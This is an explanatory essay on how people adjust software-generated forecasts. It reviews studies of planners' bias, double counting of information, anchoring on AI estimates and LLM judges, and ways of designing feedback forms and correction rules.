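Fildes and colleagues estimated such weights in their 2006 working paper, separately for increases and cuts. At the manufacturers, the best weight was about 0.45 for increases and 0.99 for cuts. Planners therefore cut forecasts by almost the right amount in response to bad news, but the company should have applied less than half of the increases they made in response to good news. At the retailer, the best weights were 0.27 for increases and 0.62 for cuts.

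They then tested several repairs on later data not used to estimate the weights. The figures below are median percentage errors, which a few extreme misses can't distort.

| Forecast | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 21.0% | 19.2% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
| Planner's full adjustment | 21.7% | 18.3% | 41.8% | 19.4% |
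| Half of each adjustment | 18.1% | 16.9% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Adjustment corrected by regression | 18.9% | 18.4% | 21.1% | 11.8% |
| Smallest half of adjustments dropped | 20.0% | 18.4% | 35.6% | 21.3% |

Regression did best at the retailer by a wide margin. At the manufacturers it improved the raised forecasts and left the lowered ones about the same, as one would expect if planners already gave bad news the right weight. The gain on the manufacturers' raised forecasts looks smaller when measured by mean percentage error, which was 42.5% for the planners, 32.9% after correction and 32.3% for the software alone. By that measure, regression removed nearly all the error the planners had added but did not improve on the software's forecasts.

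Other studies have found similar gains. Davydenko and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a line to the adjustments at a second company and reduced the error of its adjusted forecasts by about 10% on later data. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) describes research by Brau and colleagues in which a machine detects the bias in people's adjustments and corrects the forecast. This method did better than ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field.

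The reanalysis of six datasets reports the largest improvement. Its regression predicts the adjusted forecast's error from the previous period's sales, the software's forecast, the previous error and the previous adjustment. After the predicted error was removed, forecasts that managers had raised were 19% more accurate than the software's, and those they had lowered were 29% more accurate.

Some of that improvement may not come from the planners, because a regression that includes recent sales can also correct the software's own mistakes. In one such regression for the retailer in the four-company study, last week's sales got a weight of 0.59 and the planners' increases only 0.20. A company can measure what its planners contribute by fitting the regression with and without their adjustments and comparing the results.

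### Averaging with the software's forecast

A company with no records to learn from could average the adjusted forecast with the software's, which would cut every adjustment in half. Blattberg and Hoch recommended equal weights for independent forecasts, but planners who adjust start from the software's number.

Halving the adjustments helps when planners exaggerate. It improved the raised forecasts at both the manufacturers and the retailer, and Davydenko and colleagues note that a straight line fitted to their data would also give a weight close to a half. Halving works less well for cuts, where planners tended to do too little already. At the retailer, it increased the median error of lowered forecasts from 19.4% to 23.2%. It reduced the median error for the manufacturers' cuts, but the working paper traces that result to one of the three companies. A company could therefore halve the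 increases and leave the cuts alone, and would need only enough data to check that its planners follow the usual pattern.

Planners may also change their behaviour once they know about the rule. Fildes and colleagues warn in the working paper that people might distort their adjustments to get ahead of an automatic correction, or put less effort into them. A manager who knows her answer will be halved can double it to cancel the correction, and she could offset any other known weight in the same way. A regression that head office refits regularly would eventually adapt to her new habit, but until then it would apply the old weight.

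Keeping the correction rule secret would remove the temptation to exaggerate, but planners would probably notice that the final forecasts don't match what they entered. Showing them the correction and the record behind it may work better. They would still have a reason to exaggerate if the company judged them on the final number, but less of one if it judged the accuracy of the adjustments they entered.

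### Limits on size

Small adjustments achieve so little that a company could set a minimum size in its software, which would save planners' time but not make forecasts more accurate. At the manufacturers, dropping the smallest half of adjustments made little difference to the median error and raised the mean error for both increases and cuts, from 29.8% to 36.0% for cuts. Many of the small cuts were in the right direction but didn't go far enough. A planner who badly wants to make a change might also inflate it to get past the minimum.

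Limiting the size of adjustments would prevent the worst increases, but it would also block the adjustments most likely to rest on real news. A 50-unit limit would reduce the manager's increase of 100 in the promotion week to 50, leaving the forecast 70 units short. The evidence on the direction of adjustments suggests limiting only increases, perhaps by requiring a second opinion on very large ones. The software could also ask for confirmation whenever someone cuts a forecast to zero, since those cuts did so much harm. When zero is correct, for instance because the company has withdrawn the product, the manager could confirm it with one click.

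Limiting how much people can change a forecast needn't make them reject the software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that the size of the changes allowed made little difference. A company might therefore let planners make small changes mainly to keep them using the software, even if the changes don't improve accuracy. This works only if the changes do little harm, which someone has to keep checking.

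### Recorded reasons

Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners record a reason for every adjustment. In their survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% said their companies did this. None of the four companies the researchers observed did it effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but planners used it irregularly and couldn't explain their past adjustments from what they had written.

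A standard list of reasons, such as "promotion" or "price change", would be more useful than free text. The company could then work out how much past promotions had raised sales, and the next planner could start from that figure instead of a guess. Fildes and Goodwin describe software that shows planners similar past promotions for this purpose. Separate entries would also make double counting easier to spot, such as when marketing and sales both report the same promotion. Having to pick a reason might also put people off small adjustments they can't justify.

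But people are good at finding reasons. Fildes and Goodwin retell how US government bond prices rose after Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003 and fell half an hour later. A news channel attributed both movements to the capture. A planner who sees sales jump can usually think of a customer who was stocking up. So the reason is worth recording mainly because someone can check it later, and "promotion" is much easier to check than "the trend looks too low".

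### Feedback to planners

Planners at the four companies had little chance to learn from their results. Summaries of past errors weren't easy to find in their software, and a few extreme values could distort them. None of the companies reviewed why adjustments had gone in the wrong direction, so a planner could raise forecasts for years without finding out that her increases made them less accurate.

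Planners would learn more from a year's record comparing their forecasts with the software's, separately for increases and cuts, than from feedback on their latest error. The reanalysis found that they were already reacting to that error, becoming more likely to lower a forecast after the previous one had been much too high. A single error is mostly chance, so drawing attention to it could encourage more unnecessary changes.

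Even a clear record may not change what people do. The 2006 working paper cites a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor (1995), in which people kept making harmful adjustments while a display showed them that they were reducing accuracy and losing money. Professional planners might respond better because they have more time and more at stake. If they don't, the company can still use the record to correct their adjustments by regression.

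## Can people tell what the model has left out?

A manager who adjusts a forecast may double count something the software has already used. Suppose a product sells about 500 units in a normal week and 700 in the week before Christmas. The retailer's software has data from several past Decembers, so it forecasts 700 for that week. The store manager remembers how busy the shop gets at Christmas and raises the forecast to 800, making an accurate forecast 100 units too high.

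Private information can justify overruling a very good model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* retells the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a statistical model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person, but only if the model has no data on the broken leg.

An estimate can also include part of an effect that the software has no data on. Suppose a store sells 480 units in a normal week and 580 in a week with a promotion, and runs a promotion one week in five. Software with no promotion data will forecast the average, 500, every week. The manager knows that a promotion adds 100 units, but the right adjustment is +80, because the 500 already includes a fifth of the effect. In the other weeks the right adjustment is −20, which she is unlikely to suggest when nothing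 has happened. An algorithm with a record of her answers could fix both errors by subtracting 20 from her answer each week.

Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes found something close to double counting in the laboratory (*Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, 2023). They gave participants past sales, a statistical forecast and written statements about promotions, some of which had no predictive value. Some forecasts came from a model that included promotions and others from one that didn't. When the model included promotions, participants tended to misinterpret the statements and adjust too much, which made the forecasts less accurate.

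### Averaging with the algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people often don't try to separate what they know from what the algorithm has used. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, they call the alternative *naive advice weighting*. The person makes a complete prediction *h*, looks at the algorithm's estimate *m*, and settles on

final prediction = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

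The weight *w* stays the same from one prediction to the next.

Suppose the manager always splits the difference, so *w* is 0.5, and she tends to underestimate ordinary weeks. She would estimate 440 units for this one, while the software correctly estimates 500. In a promotion week, she adds 100 and gets 540.

| Week | Software | Manager's own prediction | Even average | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
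| With the promotion | 500 | 540 | 520 | 600 |
| Without it | 500 | 440 | 470 | 500 |

In the promotion week she changes the forecast by 20 units when she should change it by 100, and in the ordinary week she changes it by 30 when she should leave it alone. The right answer in the promotion week is outside the range between the two predictions, so no average of them can reach it. A weight of 2.5 on her own prediction would give the right answer that week, 600, but the same weight would give 350 in the ordinary week.

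Averaging works badly here because the manager's 540 contains both a fact that should count in full and a misreading of ordinary sales that shouldn't count at all. It works well for two opinions based on the same evidence, because their errors partly cancel.

In the first of three online experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong confirmed the bias towards a constant weight and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. People stayed too close to the algorithm's predictions when their private information was valuable and moved too far from them when that information wasn't.

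The second experiment tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people which variables the algorithm uses. This reduced prediction error by 25%, even though people still couldn't see how the algorithm worked. The same reduction in the first experiment would more than cancel a 20% increase in error, but would only shrink a 61% increase to about 21%. Listing the variables therefore helps, but some people probably keep averaging after they see the list. The third experiment reduced error by more, 34%, by steering people away from averaging altogether.

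### Too much trust in private information

A constant weight gives good private information too little influence, but professional economic forecasters seem to give their private information too much. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) studies a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in which about 40 forecasters predict growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures for the current quarter and the next four.

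The survey form prints the latest official figures beside the spaces for the forecasts, so the researchers know some of the public information every forecaster saw. They also know how much each figure surprised each forecaster, because each had predicted it a quarter earlier. If someone expected 2% growth and then reads 3%, the public news is one percentage point.

The researchers used the news in 14 such figures and each person's earlier forecast to explain how much that person revised a prediction. They treated the unexplained part of the revision as a sign of private information. Then they checked whether each part predicted the forecaster's eventual error. If forecasters used their information well, no part would predict the error.

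Forecasters overreacted to the unexplained part for almost every variable and horizon. They underreacted to public news in most cases and always stayed too close to their own earlier forecasts.

The unexplained part might include public news from outside the 14 figures, so Adam and colleagues tested whether it behaved like private information. When they replaced each person's unexplained revision with the average across all forecasters, errors fell substantially for nearly every variable. When they kept only the part specific to each individual, errors rose. This would be expected if each forecaster had a noisy private signal, since averaging removes much of the noise. But public news that all the forecasters had read would also remain after averaging, so the test doesn't fully settle whether the information was private.

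Their estimated model implies that forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. In the earlier variance example, a manager who underestimated her noise by that much would do better to ignore her private information. Suppose the effect of private events has a variance of 100 and she judges it with an error of standard deviation 20. She should count only 20% of her judgment, which gives a mean squared error of 80. If she believes the standard deviation is 10, she will count 50% and the mean squared error will be 125. If she believes it is 4, she will count 86% and the mean squared error will be about 299. Ignoring her private information would give a mean squared error of 100.

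This is an argument for leaving the final forecast to an algorithm, as Ibrahim, Kim and Tong do. If the manager is equally overconfident every week, the algorithm can scale down her adjustments and get back to 80.

Some apparent overconfidence may be strategic. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts who forecast company earnings also give their private information too much weight on average. They overweight it more when their forecast is above the consensus, and less or not at all when it is below. The overweighting also increases when analysts have more to gain from it or less to lose. Jiang and Chen conclude that incentives matter more than psychological bias. An organisation with this problem might do better to change what it rewards than to teach its forecasters statistics.

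The information people have about what a model leaves out is often poor. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, point out that much of what other departments tell forecasters about promotions has no predictive value or unknown predictive value. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews an experiment in which people persistently acted on rumours that were right 62.5% of the time and gave only the direction of a change. If sales move equally far the other way when a rumour is false, the best adjustment is only a quarter of the size of the movement.

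### Evidence that overlaps

People can also double count in the other direction, by treating an AI's prediction as new evidence when it rests on something they have already seen. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist raises that to 80% after looking at an X-ray. An AI estimates 80% from the same image. If the two readings were independent, their odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. But if both are based on the same shadow on the image, the chance is still 80%.

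Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues found that radiologists didn't account for the correlation between their own information and an AI's predictions. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call the first mistake *correlation neglect*. In their model, part of the effect of AI assistance comes from what the AI adds to the information a person already has.

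In a fact-checking experiment (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*), people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Telling such people how accurate the AI is would address only their distrust, which was the smaller cause.

### Showing what the forecast contains

A list of variables doesn't show the manager how much each one adds to or subtracts from the forecast. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tests a display that shows these amounts, using real Walmart food sales. For 30 May 2016, the display starts from a general sales level of 72 units, subtracts 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it is a Monday, and adds 43.1 for Memorial Day, which gives a forecast of about 70. A manager who was about to add 40 units for the holiday could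 see that the forecast already included an increase for it.

The participants were online workers in the United States who had management or sales roles or were students aiming for them. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three products and could earn a bonus for improving the forecasts. One group saw only the forecasts, a second also saw their components, and a third could both see and change the components. The analysis covers 75 to 78 people in each group.

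| Display | Forecasts people changed | Final error relative to the software's | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Components visible | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components visible and adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

People who saw the components made fewer changes, but the differences in accuracy weren't significant. In the group that could redraw a whole seasonal pattern, some people made very large errors doing so, and the group reported the poorest understanding of the model. Many participants in the two groups that saw the components wanted more time, practice or explanation. The simplest version took less time for the same pay, so it may have attracted workers who were more interested in the bonus.

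Participants had no information from outside the software, so they usually did best to leave its forecasts unchanged. The exception was one product whose forecast was visibly too low, and people improved it. The experiment found that such a display discourages needless changes, but it can't show whether the display helps a manager who has relevant outside information. The feature transparency experiment is better evidence on that question because its participants had private information.

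Organising the person's information may also help. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021), forecasting software broke written information about products into separate parts for people to consider. Their forecasts improved, and they made fewer and smaller adjustments.

### How much misjudgement the adjustment can bear

In the variance example, the manager's adjustment contains her error on private information (standard deviation 5) but not her error on public information (15). Now suppose she sometimes misjudges what the software has used, which adds an independent error to her adjustment.

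| Standard deviation of the added error | Error variance of the adjustment | Mean squared error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 125 | 55.6 |
| 15 | 250 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 425 | 81.0 |

The direct forecast gives 71.4, so the adjustment's advantage disappears when the added error reaches 15, the same size as the error it avoids. The manager's skill at judging promotions doesn't affect this break-even point, because both answers contain the same private error.

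A manager who habitually averages her own prediction with the software's is exactly at the break-even point, where asking for an adjustment works no better than asking for a forecast. If she reports half the gap between the two predictions as her adjustment, the algorithm can double her answer and recover her direct forecast, including her error about ordinary weeks.

Occasional double counting can be worse than consistent double counting. If the manager double counts the 40 units for a school holiday in half of all holiday weeks, and the algorithm subtracts the average excess of 20, her adjustment is still 20 units too high or too low every holiday week. This adds an error with a standard deviation of 20, so the direct forecast would be the better input in those weeks. The adjustment is better only if she double counts in fewer than about 17% of holiday weeks, or in more than about 83%,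 when she does it regularly enough for the algorithm to subtract most of the excess.

She could also make the reverse mistake and say nothing about the promotion because she assumes the software has it. The mean squared error is 20 when she reports what she knows and 100 when she doesn't, so she would have to stay silent more than 64% of the time before the direct forecast became the better choice.

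### What the feedback form needs

If a form's only question is "How far should the 500 move?", the manager has to guess what the 500 includes. The form should show what has been entered for each input, such as "Promotions entered for next week: none", because she can't tell from "the forecast uses promotions" whether anyone has entered Monday's. Where the software can calculate them, the form should also give the main contributions in units, such as "school holiday: +40".

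It would also help to ask for the event before the amount. If the manager writes "school holiday, +40", the software can point out that the forecast already includes the holiday, which it can't do if she writes only "+40". When she isn't sure about an event, she could leave the amount blank until somebody has checked, since a delay or an omission usually does less harm than counting an event twice. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites an experiment from 2000 in which asking people for a reason, or making them request an adjustment explicitly, reduced harmful adjustments while preserving useful ones.

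A company could avoid the question by having planners add their information to the model. At a British retailer that Sroginis studied, planners could add variables for special events. They could identify important events, but they added variables inconsistently and too often. The method worked less well than Sroginis had expected. It might still suit recurring events, because one new variable can serve many products.

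It is much harder to tell what a model has left out when the model is a neural network that reads images or text. The Walmart forecast is a sum of a few named parts, so the software can print them. For a network that reads X-rays, the list of inputs would have one entry, "the X-ray", and nobody could say in full which features of the image had affected the result. The radiologists described earlier had no input that the algorithms lacked, yet they could distinguish between patients whom all eight algorithms had flagged.

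A reward model that scores a chatbot's answer has processed every word of it. A reviewer who finds the answer condescending can't tell whether its low score already reflects this. If she lowers the score further, she may count the condescension twice, and if she leaves it alone, the condescension may not be counted at all. A developer could remove the condescending phrases, score the answer again and see how far the score rises. But that would show only how the model treated condescension in one answer, and someone would first have to suspect that condescension mattered to run the test.

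## Does seeing the estimate distort the feedback?

A form that asks "How far should the 500 move?" has to show the store manager the 500. If she would have forecast 590 without it, seeing it might lead her to settle on 550, and head office would receive only part of what she knows. Such anchoring can happen even when the number means nothing. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries that belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 typically said 25%, and those who saw 65 said 45%. A model's estimate does contain information, so it should influence the answer somewhat, but it is hard to tell when it has too much influence.

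### Missed errors and needless corrections

Someone who checks an AI's labels can accept a wrong label, which is a *missed error*, or change a right one, which is a *needless correction*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten greenhouse gas figures "according to the AI" and checked them against tables from company reports to judge whether each was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven answers, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

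Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. An adjustment form could have the same effect, because "no change" takes one click while disagreeing requires a number. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether labels are right and another correct the labels the first group rejects.

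Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics made more needless corrections. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong. But sceptics had an advantage in this task because most of the scored figures were wrong. If an AI were right nine times out of ten, an extra percentage point of needless corrections would reduce accuracy nine times as much as an extra point of missed errors, and sceptics might do worse than enthusiasts.

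Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a particular accounting method, and 79% of workers rejected it. Lack of knowledge probably explains much of this. The experiment had no group that worked without AI labels, so it can't show how many errors people missed because they had seen the AI's answer.

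### Labels that move towards the AI's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared workers who saw no suggestions with workers who saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 410 online workers made over 7,000 annotations. In the main task, they decided which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each of 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

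Majorities of unaided workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions, while majorities of workers who had seen the suggestions agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Unaided workers found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, but workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. A researcher studying why people got vaccinated could draw a different conclusion depending on which labels they used.

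GPT-4 also appeared much better at the task when the researchers graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missing and unwarranted labels and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The suggestions didn't save time but made people more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues had no independent record of the right labels, so seeing the AI's suggestions might have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. But given this result, human labels used to measure an AI judge's bias should come from people who haven't seen the judge's scores. In the opening section's example, the judge's scores averaged 0.6 higher than people's, and the corrected average was 6.8. If raters had seen each score and moved 40% of the way towards it, the measured gap would have been 0.36 and the corrected average 7.04.

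### AI judges that see an earlier score

Earlier scores also influence AI judges, which matters if a developer asks a second AI to do the correcting. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with many repetitions. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting a text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

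The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on messages that an older classifier had sorted into three categories, taking human labels as correct. The classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it saw only the message, but 25, or 48% fewer, when it also saw the old label. For messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label. Of the 167 that it had got right without seeing a label, it changed 17, or 10.18%, to the wrong label shown.

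These figures measure the effect of the whole block of added information, including the attempt number. Telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision didn't reduce its corrections. On one creative writing task examined more closely, the score it gave fell by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been responding more to an earlier judge's rejection of the text than to the number itself. The models could not tell that the prior scores were random, so they had some reason to mark down a text that an earlier judge had rejected.

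### When following the estimate is sensible

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes this argument about people. In the experiment he discusses, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions that confirmed it, but its accuracy in the main task was about 60%. Workers who saw the AI's predictions did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The experimenters attributed the worse results to anchoring bias. Collins replies that people could avoid them only by ignoring advice they had every reason to trust.

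When estimates are numerical, we can calculate how far a person should move toward the model's. Suppose the manager's forecasts have an error variance of 225, the software's have an error variance of 100, and the errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average of the two is 225/(225 + 100), or 69%, of the way from her forecast to the software's. If she moved only halfway, the software would have too little influence on her.

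In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with an AI's estimates after a two-week break. The experts' final answers moved nearly halfway from their own earlier estimates towards the AI's (weights of 0.55 and 0.44), and the AI's weight was greater under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of those experts might have changed their answers anyway.

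People also often give an AI too little influence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and 20% of the time if it was wrong. So they weren't very good at telling which advice to take.

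### A test for harmful anchoring

A shift towards the estimate therefore doesn't prove bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that agreement with an accurate AI can rise simply because people comply with it. A better test compares people who see the estimate with people who don't, separately for cases where the estimate is right and cases where it is wrong. The change in overall accuracy is then

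(share right × gain in accuracy when it is right) − (share wrong × loss in accuracy when it is wrong)

The figures in this table are invented. Raters label 1,000 comments as safe or unsafe, and the AI is right about 800 of them.

| Raters | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Correct labels out of 1,000 | Extra disagreement when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't see the AI's label | 75% | 75% | 750 | 50 points |
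| See it and use it selectively | 90% | 75% | 870 | 65 points |
| See it and agree more often with everything | 85% | 65% | 810 | 50 points |
| See it and agree mainly with its mistakes | 78% | 45% | 714 | 23 points |
| Always accept it | 100% | 0% | 800 | 0 points |

Seeing the label does harm in the fourth row, where the raters lose more on the AI's mistakes than they gain elsewhere. In the third row they also do worse when the AI is wrong, but they gain more than that on the other 800 comments. This net gain depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right about only 500 of the comments, the same raters would produce 750 correct labels, no more than unaided raters do.

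The last column matters to anyone paying for corrections. Unaided raters disagree with 25% of the AI's right labels and 75% of its wrong ones, a difference of 50 points. Always accepting the AI's label can be a sensible way for raters to be accurate, since it produces more correct labels than working unaided. But those labels are identical to the AI's, so the developer learns nothing from them.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern like the one in the third row. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photos and from the technical details, with explanations. Overall accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but the second group agreed with the AI more whether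 it was right or wrong. They were right 77.4% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 67.8% in the first group, and 35.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 43.8%. Both groups disagreed with the AI about 12 points more often when it was wrong than when it was right. At the same rates, if the AI had been right half the time, the second group's accuracy would have been only 0.6 points higher than the first's.

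Other experiments have compared aided people with unaided ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and online workers on tutoring decisions, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion made more mistakes than a control group that saw none. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 75.5% if the label was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper calls this overreliance, but accuracy didn't fall in either case, so the overreliance wasn't harmful by the test above.

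### A private first answer

The manager could enter her own forecast before the software's number appears, then decide whether to revise it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with 240 trainee teachers in China. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Experts had decided the best answers in advance, and half of the AI's recommendations were deliberately misleading.

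| | AI recommendation right | AI recommendation misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Answered first, then saw the AI's | 65.2% correct | 53.5% correct |
| Saw the AI's recommendation first | 66.2% correct | 37.3% correct |

With misleading advice, trainees who answered first did about as well as a group that never saw the AI, while those who saw the AI first did worse. At face value, answering first would improve overall accuracy whenever more than about 6% of recommendations were misleading. But the comparison for correct advice is imprecise, and answering first could lower accuracy there by considerably more than one point. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which tested legal judgments, had similar results. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they judged before seeing its advice. Seeing correct advice first helped in one experiment but made no significant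 difference in a second, larger one.

A private answer takes extra time, and people may then defend it, given the reluctance to switch that Berger and colleagues found. They propose having a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person breaking the tie when the two disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall, but it required a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. On their average figures, taking the AI's side in every disagreement would have been about as accurate as asking the second person. A second person is therefore worth adding mainly when people are about as accurate as the AI, or better.

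If head office lets the manager revise her first forecast, it should keep both versions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project that sorts text by attributes of the speaker, shows people the AI's labels only after they make their first judgments. Comparing those judgments with the AI's labels helped to find examples that people had overlooked.

Getting a private first answer from an AI judge takes only another call to the model with the earlier score removed. This is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore the score. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, a warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the messages but didn't reduce the drop in numerical scores. Asking the judge to reason step by step made that drop larger.

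### Evidence without the verdict

In Jain and colleagues' study, showing fact-checkers what the AI found but not what it concluded helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer, and the gain was not concentrated on the items the AI had got right. By contrast, in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, adding explanations to a visible verdict made people follow correct advice more often but didn't make them better at spotting bad advice.

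The main drawback is that somebody has to produce evidence that is useful without the verdict. This is easy enough for a factual claim with sources, but a bare score comes with no quotations. The choice of evidence can also reveal the verdict, for instance if the AI shows only passages that support its conclusion. And people who can't see the verdict can't say whether it is too high, so they have to give a whole judgment.

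### Planted errors

A developer can measure anchoring during ordinary work by planting some labels it knows are wrong. Suppose a rater catches 14 of 20 planted errors and also finds 28 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, she found about 70% of them, so there were about 40 and she missed 12. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. Her true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which would mean she missed between 5 and 30 real errors.

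The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Beck and colleagues' workers would have done very well on a test of typing mistakes and poorly on one about definitions. The developer also needs some labels it knows are right, to check that raters who expect planted errors don't start changing correct labels too. This checking takes paid time and doesn't reduce anchoring unless somebody acts on the results, for example by retraining the raters or hiding the labels from them.

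### An adjustment without the number

Head office could hide the forecast of 500, show the manager only a list of what the software has used, and ask her what is missing and how many units that will add. She can answer "the promotion, up by 100" without the forecast influencing her. Unlike a full forecast made privately, this answer also excludes her errors about an ordinary week, provided the list makes clear what she should leave out.

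But she can't notice that a forecast is absurd if she never sees it. If someone entered the wrong price and the software forecast only 50 units as a result, head office would add her 100 and order stock for 150. Head office could prevent this by showing her the forecast after she answers, with a separate box for reporting anything that looks wrong. Her original adjustment would stay unchanged. Some effects also depend on the size of the forecast. If a promotion usually raises sales by a fifth, she should be able to answer "20%" and let the software convert it into units.

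## Is "too high" or "too low" enough?

A store manager who doesn't know whether a promotion will add 60 units or 150 can still be sure that a forecast of 500 is too low. Asking her only for the direction spares her from estimating the size, which is probably what she does worst. Planners at the three British manufacturers got the direction of most of their increases right, but the best weight on the size of those increases was only about 0.45. Someone still has to turn "too low" into a number, and the result depends on how they do it.

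### Where repeated votes lead

The simplest method is to move the forecast by a small fixed step after each report, up for "too low" and down for "too high". Suppose a product sells 400 units in 60% of weeks and 800 in the other 40%. Nobody can predict which kind of week is coming, and the software forecasts 500. After each week the manager reports only whether the forecast was too high or too low, and head office moves it 10 units.

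Six votes in ten are "too high", so the forecast falls by 2 units a week on average. It keeps falling even at 410, which is still too high in 60% of weeks. After about 50 weeks it reaches 400 and stays close to it. With equal steps, a forecast stops drifting only where "too high" and "too low" votes are equally common, which is at the *median*, the middle outcome when all outcomes are sorted.

If the manager reported full residuals, head office would get −100 in 60% of weeks and +300 in the rest. These average +60, which would raise the forecast to 560, the mean. The two kinds of feedback move the same forecast in opposite directions because every vote counts the same, although the misses in the good weeks are three times as large.

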